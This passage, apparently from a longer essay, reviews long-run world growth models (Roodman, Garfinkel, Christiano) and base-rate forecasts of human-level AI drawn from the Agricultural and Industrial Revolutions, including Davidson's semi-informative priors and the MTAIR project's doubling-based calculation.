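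Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this result because it assumes that technology improves at a fixed rate, however rich the society is. Roodman finds that implausible because richer societies spend more on research. He concludes in the technical paper that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. But in his example labour grows as fast as everything else, which no longer happens because birth rates have fallen.

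### Roodman's model of world output

The smooth equation doesn't account for shocks such as plagues, wars or lucky inventions. Roodman added shocks using stochastic calculus, the mathematics of quantities that change at random from moment to moment. In his model a shock has lasting effects, because an economy that loses output also grows more slowly afterwards.

He fitted the model to GWP from 10,000 BC to 2019. He used output rather than population because he thinks output better reflects a society's capacity to innovate, and he left out earlier dates because the figures for them are especially conjectural. In a comment on the forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, he puts B at about 0.55.

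In a sample of twenty simulated histories that start in 10,000 BC, output diverges to infinity before 3000 BC in one and still hasn't diverged by AD 5000 in others. The median year of divergence is 1527. Starting from actual output in 2019 moves the median to 2047 and narrows the 95% range to 16 years either side. The chance that output never diverges is then 1 in 10^69. Roodman points out that his calculation leaves out any doubt about whether the model has the right structure. That doubt matters most here, because nobody can be as sure as those odds imply that an equation with four parameters describes the world economy.

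He also tested whether the Industrial Revolution was an ordinary fluctuation. He refitted the model to the data up to 1700 and simulated growth from there to 1820. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. He then repeated this for other dates, each time including all the earlier data. The results for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile, and all four results since 1990 were low. If the model were right, the fourteen results would scatter evenly, without runs of high or low values, and the chance of any given three all landing in the top tenth would be one in a thousand.

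Roodman concludes that growth in the 19th century broke with the past, and that his model isn't flexible enough to account for such a large and sudden event. This concession is important because both revolutions look like gentle ripples on his graph of the long-run trend. The test provides little evidence about farming, however. The series starts in 10,000 BC and its next figure is for 5000 BC, so it contains no growth rate for foragers to compare with the farming era's.

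The slowdown since about 1960 is as big a problem for the model as the 19th century is. With B at 0.55, each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by nearly half. Yet growth between 2000 and 2019 was slightly slower than in the second half of the 20th century.

The date of 2047 also depends on ignoring the slowdown, because the model calculates growth from the size of the economy without separately accounting for its recent growth rate. By the formula for the time left, an economy 28 years from the end date should be growing at about 6.5% a year, but the actual rate between 2000 and 2019 was 3.6%. Putting that rate into the formula gives about 50 years, and a date near 2070. Even that assumes growth starts to accelerate again immediately. If growth stays at 3.6%, applying the formula in 2040 will again give about 50 years.

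On a smooth path that ends in 2047, world output would grow by almost 70% between 2019 and 2026, or about 7.5% a year. Actual growth has been far slower, and the period includes a deep recession in 2020. Seven years of data are too few to reject a model that covers twelve thousand years, but they have moved its median date later.

Roodman treats the result with caution. He says the world economy has grown more slowly and steadily over the past fifty years than his model predicts, and that nobody can tell whether this is permanent or a pause of a century or so. He expects output to stay finite because new techniques take time to spread, though growth could still become very fast. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed. He takes the model's tendency to diverge as a sign that the world economy is less stable than standard theory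 assumes, and could rise or fall sharply.

### Garfinkel's critique and the ancient data

In the forum post, the researcher Ben Garfinkel questioned whether growth had accelerated at all before modern times. He tested what he calls the Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis, the claim that from the beginning of farming until the 20th century the growth rate tended to rise in proportion to the size of the economy. He accepts that growth sped up greatly in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. But he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and he thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well.

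His main argument concerns the data. Roodman (2020) concedes in a draft of his paper that calling ancient output "observed" stretches the truth.

Estimates of early world output usually multiply estimated population by an income close to subsistence. Roodman's series starts with 4 million people at $400 each, or $1.6 billion. Before about 1500, the output series is therefore mostly the population series in different units, and a pattern that appears in both rests on the same population data. De Long also inferred income from population growth, so if his population figures rise too quickly in some period, his incomes for that period are too high as well.

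The population figures come from very few sources. Newberry notes that the economic historian Angus Maddison relied heavily on a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones for all his pre-1500 estimates. Guinnane (2023) considers statistical results based on the atlas unreliable. McEvedy and Jones often inferred a population from their view of the local economy, so anyone who uses their figures to measure economic growth is partly measuring that view. They also rounded their numbers, and the resulting errors aren't the random noise that most statistical methods assume. Garfinkel traced Kremer's estimates for the years between 10,000 BC and 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

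Plausible errors in the population estimates are enough to remove the acceleration. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who disagreed with much of the critique, accepted that the apparent speed-up after AD 1 would disappear if the population estimate for that year were off by a factor of 1.5. The table shows this using De Long's figures of 4 million people in 10,000 BC and 425 million in 1500.

| Population in AD 1 | Yearly growth, 10,000 BC to AD 1 | Yearly growth, AD 1 to 1500 |
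|---|---|---|
| 170 million (De Long's figure) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million (half as large again) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

With the higher figure, which is well within Roodman's error range for AD 1, growth slowed. These estimates therefore can't show whether growth accelerated between the start of farming and 1500.

Newer work hasn't settled the matter. Yakovenko used a more recent reconstruction, the History Database of the Global Environment, for the years up to 1799. He finds roughly exponential growth until 3000 BC, then a gradual acceleration, and around 1693 a switch to a curve on which the yearly increase in population is about four times as large. He calculates that about 0.2 billion people would be alive today if the early exponential growth had continued, and 0.8 billion if the gradual acceleration had continued without the later switch. The actual number is about 8 billion. So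 the acceleration within the farming era accounts for a factor of four and the change around 1700 for a factor of ten. The factor of ten is harder to dismiss than the factor of four, which still depends on conjectural ancient figures.

*Changing the Direction of the Economic and Demographic Research* (Nielsen 2017) reaches the opposite conclusion by a similar method. With B = 1, a graph of 1 divided by population over time is a straight line. Nielsen argues that no take-off ever occurred because the data since AD 1000 follow such a line closely. But the paper also reports a major shift to slower growth around AD 1, and for Africa it needs two lines that meet in about 1870. Because the method permits a new line wherever the data bend, it can't easily show that growth had no breaks.

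Garfinkel also looked at evidence that doesn't depend on historians' guesses. Archaeologists can date organic remains by their radiocarbon and use the number from each period as a rough guide to population. These records often show isolated bursts of growth in particular regions, which the original studies tend to link to the start of intensive farming. Roodman called this his favourite part of the critique. Christiano distrusts the method because people who change how they live also change what they leave behind, and he suspects that researchers may date "intensive" farming from the moment growth picks up. Garfinkel thinks there is about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data are almost useless for this question. He had also used genetic estimates of past population, but largely gave them up after a commenter explained that they don't measure the number of people and can fall while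 that number rises.

### The exchange over B

Roodman mainly objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong value of B. The Hyperbolic Growth Hypothesis says that the growth rate is proportional to size, which means B = 1. But output reaches infinity at a finite date for any B above 0, and Roodman's own estimate is 0.55. Evidence against B = 1 therefore counts against Kremer's original result, but doesn't settle whether growth has been accelerating towards such a date.

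Garfinkel agreed that whether B is above 0 is the more important question, and that his document had mixed the two questions in places. The difference matters for his own regression on population up to 1700, which put B between about −0.2 and 0.5. That range excludes 1, but it includes both 0, which would mean exponential growth with no acceleration, and values only slightly below Roodman's, which would mean a good deal of acceleration. The comparison with Roodman is loose, because his estimate is for output and also uses the modern data.

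Kremer's theory doesn't need B = 1 either. It gives that value if existing technology helps people invent, so that the same population always raises technology by the same percentage. Garfinkel points out that without this help, growth would be proportional to population to the power of two-thirds, and would still go to infinity, though more slowly.

Roodman's second complaint, which he also makes against Hanson, was about quality of fit. Any curve fits any data if the error term can absorb whatever is left over, so a proper test requires specifying in advance what the errors should look like. Garfinkel accepted this too, but added that he gives little weight to any result about ancient growth that depends on the choice of statistical method, because the data are so poor.

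### A few distinct changes

If the ancient data can't be used to choose between the two readings, we need other evidence. Garfinkel leans towards a "phase transition", in which the Industrial Revolution removed some barrier to growth or started a new feedback loop. In the version he finds most likely, growth in each earlier era was erratic but stayed below a rough ceiling that differed from era to era.

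One of his reasons is that most prominent economic historians he has read describe a transition of this kind. Another is that the Industrial Revolution was very local. Britain produced a hugely disproportionate share of the key inventions, while China, with something like thirty times as many people, is usually thought to have made negligible technical progress in the same period. That is hard to explain if large populations cause fast growth. He also argues that economies before coal relied on plants to feed their workers and animals and to heat their homes, which made it very hard to raise energy use per person.

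Christiano was not persuaded. Three separate exponentials have more parameters than one accelerating curve, so they should fit the data better even if they are wrong, but he thinks they fit the period after 1500 badly. Farming and industrial societies also differ in energy, education, institutions and attitudes. If all of these affect growth, he argues, there has to be a reason they changed together, because changes at different times would add up to a smooth acceleration. Garfinkel replied that historians generally believe they did change within the same few centuries. He added that a transition that spread from country to country needn't look like a neat sum of exponentials in the world total. The arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas also distorts the figures for those centuries.

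Some of the disagreement is about scale. The economic historian Anton Howes observed in the same discussion that every improvement eventually stops adding growth, as tractors do once all the farms have them. A rise that looks smooth is many such improvements close together. A great advance in manufacturing in 1300 would barely have changed total output, because nearly everyone worked on the land. Christiano likewise thinks that a small, fast-growing group can produce an apparent break in the world total once it is large enough to affect that total. Growth might therefore be sudden in one country or industry and gradual for the world, or the reverse, and we can't always distinguish these cases using only data on world output.

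### What is left to count

Karnofsky had used Roodman's projection in his own writing, and in Cold Takes he considers what would remain of his case if Garfinkel were right. He would have to drop the projection, but he expects that a forecast based on the alternative, a series of growth modes, would still show a good chance of explosive growth this century, as Hanson's does. He admits that there is no very strong reason for the modes to follow a pattern. Theoretical arguments that AI could speed up growth would lose some historical support but wouldn't depend on it. He also thinks that both readings of history count against dismissing a coming acceleration on the grounds that growth has always been constant.

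If growth accelerated continuously, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions would be periods that historians picked out from a curve with no natural divisions. There would then be no separate revolutions to count, and so no base rate for a third. Extrapolating the curve would still predict fast growth at some date, but not whether human-level AI or something else would cause it.

Christiano defends a looser version of continuous acceleration that keeps a kind of base rate. He thinks that growth accelerates more or less at random, on a timescale set by the current growth rate, so there is a significant chance of acceleration with each doubling of output. A forecaster can then count doublings, as Hanson does, without having to decide which accelerations were revolutions. Christiano also accepts that several decades of stagnation make further stagnation more likely. He says only "maybe,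 maybe not" about whether history points to another acceleration soon.

If the two revolutions were distinct changes, they can still serve as a reference class. Garfinkel suggests that someone convinced of this should ask how likely growth is to jump again, given that it has jumped twice. He thinks the probability that it ever does should be above 50%, depending on the starting assumptions, but this doesn't tell us when. Roodman finds distinct episodes quite plausible but puts significant weight on their all being in the past, and another commenter suggests that growth may fade as the world runs out of transformative inventions. Garfinkel's reasons for believing in distinct changes also don't support measuring the time between revolutions in doublings of output. Coal, trade and institutions may have mattered a great deal without depending on how many times output had doubled since the last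 revolution.

The evidence for a distinct break also differs between the two revolutions. Roodman's percentiles and Yakovenko's curves both show a break around the Industrial Revolution, but their series begin too late to show what happened when farming replaced foraging. Christiano doubts that the Industrial Revolution was a separate event, but finds a break more plausible for farming. Farmed food could have increased steadily from almost nothing while foraged food stayed about the same, and total growth would have jumped once farming supplied most of the diet. He adds that the case for continuous acceleration would be weaker if forager populations had not been growing at all, but the figures from before 10,000 BC are too poor to settle that.

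## Davidson's ceiling on the yearly chance of human-level AI

If the two revolutions were distinct events, their rarity is a reason to doubt that another is about to happen. Davidson used this rarity to set an upper limit on the chance that a single year of research produces human-level AI. He asked what someone should believe if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much time, labour and computing power went into AI research, and that it hadn't yet succeeded. This person can't judge how close AI is to human level. According to Open Philanthropy's summary of his report, they could still consider that a well-funded field is trying to build AGI, that research has produced many impressive technologies over the past few centuries, and that developments with as large an effect as AGI would have are very rare.

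To combine general considerations like these with the record of failure since 1956, Davidson started with a rule from the 18th century.

### Laplace's rule of succession

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days, and asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow. Dividing sunrises by days gives 100%, even after only three days. The same method would give AI research no chance of ever succeeding, because it has not succeeded so far.

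Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, p, and that at the start every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In Davidson's version, a trial is a year of AI research and success is human-level AI. A failed year has probability 1 − p, so it makes high values of p less credible. After n failures, each value of p has a weight of (1 − p)^n, and the chance of success on the next trial is the weighted average of p:

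∫ p(1 − p)^n dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2), with both integrals running from 0 to 1

Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer written with Davidson's feedback, explains this more simply. The forecaster behaves as if they had already observed one "virtual" success and one "virtual" failure before the real trials began. After n real failures, the forecaster counts one success in n + 2 observations.

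Davidson counts 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021. Multiplying the yearly chances of failure for the 16 years to 2036 gives 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, which equals 65/81, so the chance of success in that period is about 20%.

With no failures yet, the rule gives 1/2, so in 1956 it would have given a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year and a 91% chance within ten years. Davidson considers this absurd because ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year. The excess optimism also affects later forecasts, because the calculation counts only the 64 failures as reason to doubt that human-level AI will arrive next year and leaves out the doubts a sensible person would have had before the first failure.

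The answer also depends on the length of a trial, even when nothing about AI changes. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls from 91% to 83%. If each lasts a month, it rises to 99%.

### The first-trial probability

Davidson's solution is to let the forecaster choose the chance of success on the first trial, instead of fixing it at one half. He calls this the first-trial probability and writes it as 1/γ. It measures how hard the project looked before anyone had tried. If there is one virtual success and γ − 1 virtual failures, the chance of success on the next trial after n real failures is

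1/(γ + n)

Laplace's rule is the case where γ is 2. The chances of failure cancel as before, which gives a formula for the chance of at least one success in the next k trials:

k/(γ + n + k − 1)

Before any failures, this equals one half when k is γ − 1, so a first-trial probability of 1/300 means even odds of success within 299 years. A forecaster who thinks in decades can use this to choose the first-trial probability. The length of a trial then matters little, because monthly trials are more numerous but each has a smaller chance of success.

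A forecaster learns less from failure the less likely success seemed at the start. In Davidson's example, a traveller arrives in an unfamiliar country and sees no rain for ten days. If they had expected rain on half of all days, their estimate of the daily chance of rain falls from 1/2 to 1/12. If they had expected it on one day in fifty, their estimate falls only from 1/50 to 1/60. In the same way, 64 years without human-level AI reduce a starting estimate of its yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but from 1/300 only to 1/364.

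Davidson also has to choose the number of virtual successes. With v virtual successes and n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(γ + n/v), so a smaller v makes each failure lower the chance more. Davidson compares the effect of 50 failures on a starting chance of 1/100. The chance falls to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, 1/150 with one, and 1/105 with ten. He finds the drop to 1/600 much too large and the drop to 1/105 much too small. He prefers values between one half and one, and mostly uses one.

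### From two events to 1 in 130

The remaining input, the first-trial probability, matters most in the calculation. Epoch AI warns that the conclusions depend heavily on the choice of reference classes. Davidson uses four, three of which concern the record of research fields and of mathematics. The fourth, which includes the two revolutions, is "technological development that has a transformative effect on the nature of work and society".

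Davidson uses roughly how often transformative developments have occurred in history to estimate the chance that one occurs in any given year. If human-level AI would be transformative, its arrival would count as one of these developments. The chance that it arrives in a given year therefore can't be higher than the chance that at least one transformative development occurs that year.

Davidson assumes that two transformative events have occurred, and that the chance of such an event in a given year is proportional to that year's technological progress. He concludes that the first-trial probability should be below 1/130. He doesn't name the two events in his table of reference classes, but the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions are the obvious candidates. He gives the calculation in a supplement.

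The assumption about progress keeps the long foraging era from dominating the count. Davidson uses three possible measures of that progress to weight ancient years. Weighting by population assumes that twice as many people make twice as much progress. He considers economic growth a better guide to technology than population, though it is harder to measure for ancient times. He thinks growth in French output per head is the most relevant of the three, but also the most uncertain. He chose France because it has usable data and was close to the technological frontier in both Roman and modern times. But he expects French incomes to understate ancient progress, because that progress often increased the population instead of income per person.

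These weights allow a rough check on the ceiling, though Davidson does not do this calculation himself. They make the period from 5000 BC to 1956 equivalent to 168 modern years by population, 220 by economic growth and 139 by French output per head. Two revolutions in 139 to 220 years is one every 70 to 110 years. But farming began well before 5000 BC, so the period should start earlier. On De Long's figures, output doubled about two and a half times between 300,000 BC and 5000 BC, which would take about 45 years at modern rates of growth. Adding these to the 220 years by economic growth gives 265 modern years, or one revolution roughly every 130 years.

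The match is closer than the method's precision justifies. A ceiling of 1/130 is a reasonable reading of the record, but measuring progress by French output per head is also reasonable, and it nearly doubles the ceiling, to nearer 1/70. Incomes hardly grew before 5000 BC, so on that measure the earlier period adds almost nothing.

A yearly chance can also be converted into a chance per economic doubling. World output most recently took 19 years to double, and 19 yearly trials, the first with a 1/130 chance, have a combined chance of 19/148, or about 13%. This is close to the one in eight per doubling implied by Hanson's hunting and farming modes. The agreement is only weak confirmation, because both calculations divide the same two events by roughly the same amount of growth.

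### Why it is a ceiling

Human-level AI is only one of the developments that could transform work and society. Hanson's candidates for the next growth mode also included advanced nanotechnology. To turn the ceiling into an estimate, a forecaster would have to multiply it by the chance that the next transformative development is human-level AI. If that chance is one half, the ceiling of 1/130 becomes an estimate of 1/260, and if it is one quarter, 1/520. Davidson's best single guess, based on all four reference classes, is 1/300 or perhaps higher. A figure of 1/300 would correspond to a chance of 43%, but he didn't derive it this way, and there is no obvious way to measure that chance from history.

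He also treats the ceiling as flexible. His preferred range for the first-trial probability is 1/1000 to 1/100, which extends above the 1/130 ceiling. He calls all his constraints merely suggestive and says that one could reasonably differ from them by a factor of three or more in either direction. For this ceiling, a factor of three gives a range of about 1/390 to 1/43.

Davidson calls the class "somewhat informative" and gives two reasons for using it. He thinks a technology's impact is some evidence of how hard it is to develop. The class also addresses a common objection to AGI forecasts, that anything with such a large impact is unrealistic. Someone who doubts human-level AI only because changes that large are rare has a reason to keep the yearly chance below about 1 in 130, but not to treat it as practically zero.

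Davidson gives the class limited weight because it has very few members, and possibly none. Farming and industry changed nearly everyone's work over centuries, but neither produced anything that could do virtually every cognitive task. If human-level AI would be more transformative than both, as Davidson accepts it might be, then no past event is comparable and a simple count gives a rate of zero. Laplace's rule would avoid a zero rate, giving about 1/267 for 265 modern years without a success, which is half the original ceiling. If only the Industrial Revolution counts as comparable, one event in the same period gives about 1/265. These figures are arithmetic on the rough check above, but they show how much the ceiling depends on which events belong in the class.

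The ceiling also applies only if human-level AI would be transformative. Davidson thinks it would probably have a massive impact on society, but not everyone agrees. A forecaster who expects human-level AI to be useful but undramatic, perhaps because firms adopt it slowly, has no reason to accept a limit drawn from the two revolutions, or to expect long timelines on that basis.

### The chance by 2036

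With 64 failures by the end of 2020, a first-trial probability of 1/130 gives a chance of 16/(130 + 64 + 15), or about 7.7%, over the remaining 16 years. Davidson doesn't list this case, but the result falls between two that he does list, 8.9% for 1/100 and 4.2% for 1/300.

If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures and ten years will remain. The table applies the same formula from that date. Its last column keeps the period at 16 years to separate the effect of the extra failures from that of the shorter period.

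| First-trial probability | By 2036, from the end of 2020 | By 2036, from the end of 2026 | By 2042, from the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 12% | 18% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% | 8.6% |
| 1/130 | 7.7% | 4.8% | 7.4% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.5% |

Almost all of the fall from 7.7% to 4.8% comes from having six fewer years left. The six additional failures reduce the yearly chance only from 1/194 to 1/200. By design, the calculation ignores everything AI systems learned to do from 2021 to 2026 and treats those years like any other six years of failure. When Davidson assumed that AGI would not arrive by 2025, his overall central estimate for 2036 also fell, from 8.0% to 4.6%.

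The chance by 2036 could be higher than 7.7%, because that figure combines the ceiling with 64 years of failed AI research. Those failures are evidence that AI is hard, but only weak evidence about how often the world produces transformative developments in general. If that rate stays at 1/130 a year, the chance of at least one such development in 16 years is 11.6%, and human-level AI could in principle account for all of it.

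Some of Davidson's other estimates are higher than this figure. He argues that a calendar year may be the wrong trial for a field that is growing unusually fast, and tries counting each 1% increase in total researcher-years as a trial instead. He assumes that AI research grows by 11% a year, against 4.3% for American research as a whole, so a year of AI research contains about two and a half times as many trials as a year in a typical field. This raises his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%. The same adjustment raises the result for 1/130, the rate that leaves no room for any other transformative development, from 7.7% to about 12%. When he counts increases in computing power instead, his central estimate is 15%.

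These adjustments are hard to reconcile with the ceiling. Davidson ties the chance of a transformative development to overall technological progress, which doesn't speed up just because one field hires more people or buys more computers. To justify the higher numbers, a forecaster has to argue either that AI is already speeding up technology in general, or that the past rate of transformative developments is a poor guide to a period with this much investment in AI. Both arguments rely on details of AI, which Davidson had set out to exclude.

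### Counting the years before 1956

The same weights give a lower forecast if the centuries before 1956 count as failed attempts at human-level AI. The figures are the chances of human-level AI by 2036, as seen from the end of 2020. The figure in the 1/130 row comes from putting Davidson's counts into the formula above, and the others are his own.

| First-trial probability | Nothing before 1956 | Weighted by population | Weighted by economic growth | Weighted by French output per head |
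|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 4.6% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| 1/130 | 7.7% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 4.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 3.1% |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The choice between the three measures matters little here. Even Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2 gives between 5.3% and 7.3% once the earlier years count, so a very early start rules out high forecasts whatever the first-trial probability. But an early start can't justify a forecast much below 1% unless the first-trial probability was very low.

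Starting earlier also gives the same forecasts from 1956 on as starting in 1956 with a lower first-trial probability. With French output per head as the weight, someone who starts in 5000 BC with a chance of 1/100 reaches 1956 with a chance of 1/239, because the 139 failures add to γ.

Applying this adjustment to the ceiling arguably counts the same history twice. The figure of 1/130 comes from spreading two transformative events over the whole of past progress, so it already reflects the long wait between them. The adjustment then counts the ancient years again as failed attempts at AI. The 7.7% in the first column seems better for someone who relies mainly on the two revolutions.

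### The reviewers

Robin Hanson was among the academics who reviewed the report before publication. Hanson (2020) opens *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* by saying that an ideal mathematical paper puts its assumptions and conclusions at the front, so readers who trust the authors can skip the rest. In other papers, key assumptions are scattered throughout and readers have to dig for them. The ceiling of 1/130 is a fair example of this difficulty, because a reader who sees it in a table can't tell which measure of progress produced it or how far back the count goes, and either choice can change it a good deal.

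Davidson credits two other reviewers, the philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser, with connecting the number of virtual successes to reference classes. If AGI were strongly linked to a single class whose members were all about equally difficult, a forecaster could be confident of the first-trial probability and should use more virtual successes, so that failures would change it less. If several different classes seem relevant, the forecaster should use fewer. The two revolutions are far from the first case. With a first-trial probability of 1/130, using half a virtual success instead of one makes the 64 failures count double and lowers the chance by 2036 from 7.7% to 5.7%.

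Reviewers also suggested other reference classes. One was very hard ancient ambitions, such as immortality, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the moon. Another used the time from the first idea for a technology to its realisation, as with flight from the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers. A third used the growth of the world economy and treated AGI as arriving when gross world product passes some milestone. Davidson wasn't sure what first-trial probabilities these would give.

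## The MTAIR calculation: two revolutions in fourteen doublings

Davidson used the rarity of the two revolutions only to set an upper limit on the yearly chance of human-level AI. Also in 2021, the Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project used that rarity to estimate the chance itself, and counted economic doublings instead of weighted years. This is the most explicit attempt to derive a base rate from the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, and anyone can check its steps by hand.

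The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), aims to map the main hypotheses, uncertainties and disagreements in debates about catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The map is a set of linked boxes in Analytica, a program for building decision models. One part estimates when high-level machine intelligence will arrive. MTAIR uses this term for machines that can do, or quickly learn to do, almost all the economically relevant information-processing tasks that people do.

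MTAIR estimates the date of human-level AI by several methods. One follows particular technical routes, such as scaling up deep learning or emulating a brain, and another extrapolates the spread of automation. A further method, which closely follows Davidson, compares human-level AI with past developments. The two revolutions are one of its two reference classes, and ambitious research projects are the other. The final date is a weighted average of all these methods, so MTAIR never meant the base rate to be a forecast on its own. It also presented the numbers as a sketch of its planned calculation, with "perhaps" before most of them.

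### From two events to a yearly chance

Like Hanson, MTAIR compares economic eras by how much output grew in them, not by how many years they lasted.

MTAIR estimates that world output doubled between 2 and 10 times before farming. The low figure counts from the appearance of *Homo sapiens* about 300,000 years ago, and the high one from the appearance of the genus *Homo* about two million years ago. MTAIR uses the midpoint, 6. Output doubled about 8 more times between the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. That makes two revolutions in 14 doublings, or a chance of 1/7 (about 14%) per doubling.

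At 3% growth a year, a doubling takes 23.4 years. A yearly chance p that adds up to 1/7 over that time has to satisfy

(1 − p)^23.4 = 6/7

which gives 0.66%. MTAIR rounds this to 0.7%.

De Long's series gives almost the same counts where it can be compared. Output doubled 2.0 times between 300,000 BC and 10,000 BC, and 8.4 times from then until 1750. Hanson's fits give just under 9 doublings for hunting since two million BC, so MTAIR's upper figure of 10 is slightly high. The figure of 6 is harder to defend than either end of the range, because MTAIR doesn't tie it to a starting date.

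### The years since 1840

A rate of 0.7% a year describes what someone might have expected just after the Industrial Revolution. Since then there has been a long wait with no third transition, and MTAIR lowers the chance to allow for it. It uses Davidson's update rule with one virtual success:

P = 1/(Y + 143)

Y is the number of years without success, and 143 is 1 divided by 0.7%. MTAIR starts the count in 1840, its date for the end of the Industrial Revolution. For 2022 that gives 1/(182 + 143), or about 0.3%.

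MTAIR's example stops there, but the same rule gives later forecasts. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2026, Y is 187 at the start of 2027. The chance over the next ten years is then 10/339, or about 3%, and the chance by the end of 2100 is 74/403, or about 18%. A constant 0.7% a year, not updated for the wait since 1840, would give 7% and 41%, both more than twice as high.

MTAIR starts counting in 1840, more than a century before AI research began, because it treats each earlier transition as in effect "attempted" from the end of the one before. The time before agriculture counts even though foragers weren't trying to invent it, so for consistency the time since 1840 should count too. Starting in 1956 with the same rule would raise the ten-year chance from 3% to 4.5% and the chance by 2100 from 18% to 26%.

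If the clock measures the wait for a transition of any kind, the result is the chance of any third transition, and human-level AI is only one candidate. MTAIR nevertheless treats it as the chance of human-level AI. As with Davidson's ceiling, a forecaster who thinks the next transition is as likely to come from something else as from AI should halve the figures, to about 1.5% over ten years and 9% by 2100. Metaculus' essay on the same subject, *phase transitions and agi*, separates the question of how likely a new phase of growth is in the near future from the question of how likely AGI is to cause it.

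MTAIR also confuses the mean with the median. It sets the rule so that there is a 50% chance of success within about 143 years, but at a constant 0.7% a year, 143 years is the mean wait. The median is lower, about 99 years, because a few very long waits pull up the mean. Replacing 143 with 100 in the formula raises the chance for 2022 only from 0.31% to 0.35%.

### Which choices matter

The number of doublings before farming is the least certain input. The table shows how the forecast changes at each end of MTAIR's range. MTAIR gives the range and the middle row's values up to 2022. The other values come from applying the same method.

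| Doublings before farming | Chance per doubling | Yearly chance before the update | Yearly chance in 2022 | Ten years from 2027 | By the end of 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 0.95% | 0.35% | 3.3% | 20% |
| 6 | 14% | 0.7% | 0.31% | 2.9% | 18% |
| 10 | 11% | 0.5% | 0.26% | 2.5% | 16% |

The starting rates differ by almost a factor of two, but the forecasts differ by less than a third because the years since 1840, which are the same in every row, make up about half or more of the denominator. Whether to begin with *Homo sapiens* or with the whole genus therefore matters little, at least for this purpose.

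A less obvious problem is that the rule measures the first two waits in doublings but the third in years, as if the economy had grown by 3% a year since 1840. At that rate output would have doubled 8 times by 2026, but the real number is nearer 7. Roodman's figure for 1820 is $741 billion and De Long's for 2000 is $38,282 billion, which is 5.7 doublings, and output doubled again by 2019. Starting the count in 1840 instead of 1820 removes roughly as much growth as extending it from 2019 to 2026 adds.

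If we count doublings throughout, the chance for the next doubling is 1/(7 + 7), or about 7%. At 3% growth, that is still 0.3% a year, 3.2% over ten years and 20% by 2100. The shortcut is harmless here, but it hides that the forecast depends on future growth. At 2% growth, a doubling would take 35 years and the yearly chance would fall to 0.2%.

The weight given to the 7 doublings since 1840 matters somewhat more. The rule uses one virtual success, but this class contains two actual successes. Counting both means dividing two revolutions by all 21 doublings, including those 7, which gives a 9.5% chance for the next doubling instead of 7%. The ten-year chance rises from about 3% to about 4%.

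The assumption that a long wait makes success less likely affects the result far more than any of these differences. Before applying the rule, MTAIR remarks that someone in 1840 might have expected the next transition after around 5 to 10 doublings. If every point in that range were equally likely, then with 7 doublings gone, 3 would remain. At 3% growth they would take 70 years, so a transition would be certain by 2097. The chance over the next ten years would be about 14%, compared with the 3% that the rule gives from the same two revolutions and the same counts.

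Hanson likewise assumed that eras last for similar amounts of growth, and the Metaculus essay puts each phase at about 10 doublings of world product, give or take a factor of two. But the essay warns that the sample is small, and concludes only that it wouldn't be surprising if the industrial phase ended soon.

Whether eras have a typical length depends on how many times output doubled before farming, which is the most uncertain number in MTAIR's calculation. The two eras look alike if output doubled 10 times before farming and 8 times after it, but they differ by a factor of four if it doubled only twice before farming. Nobody has given a strong reason why an era should end after a certain number of doublings, so the falling chance seems the safer choice. It also works whether or not the eras were similar.

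### Why output should measure the wait

Calendar years work badly, and MTAIR gives a further reason to count doublings of output instead. It argues that growth in the main input to the next transition is what matters in each era. That input was arguably the number of people before the Agricultural Revolution and the size of the economy before the Industrial Revolution.

Output can stand in for both because income per head hardly changed among foragers, so output doubled roughly when population did. In De Long's series, income per head rises only from $340 in 300,000 BC to $344 in 10,000 BC, while population and output both double twice. De Long's method partly assumes this agreement, but the assumption is reasonable for foragers living near subsistence.

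Even in the farming era, the choice between population and output makes little difference. Population doubled about 7.5 times between 10,000 BC and 1750, while output doubled 8.4 times. Using population for both eras would change the chance per doubling from 14% to about 15%. We therefore can't use the two revolutions to determine which measure is right.

After 1840 they separate. Output has doubled about 7 times since then, and population fewer than three times. If the number of people is what brings on transitions, much less of the relevant growth has happened, and the next doubling of population may never come. With a starting chance of 1/7 per doubling and population growing by 1% a year, the yearly chance today would be about 0.15%, half the figure for output. (Whether either quantity helped to cause the revolutions is a historical question, and MTAIR's argument assumes an answer to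 it.)

### Counting computing power instead

The same reasoning led MTAIR to a much more radical substitution, of computing power for output. If the main input changes from one transition to the next, the main input to human-level AI might be neither people nor output. Many AI researchers think that progress in algorithms comes mainly from having more computing power. MTAIR leaves open whether they are right, and adds a second version of its calculation for people who think they are. That version measures the two historical waits in doublings of output and the third in doublings of computing power.

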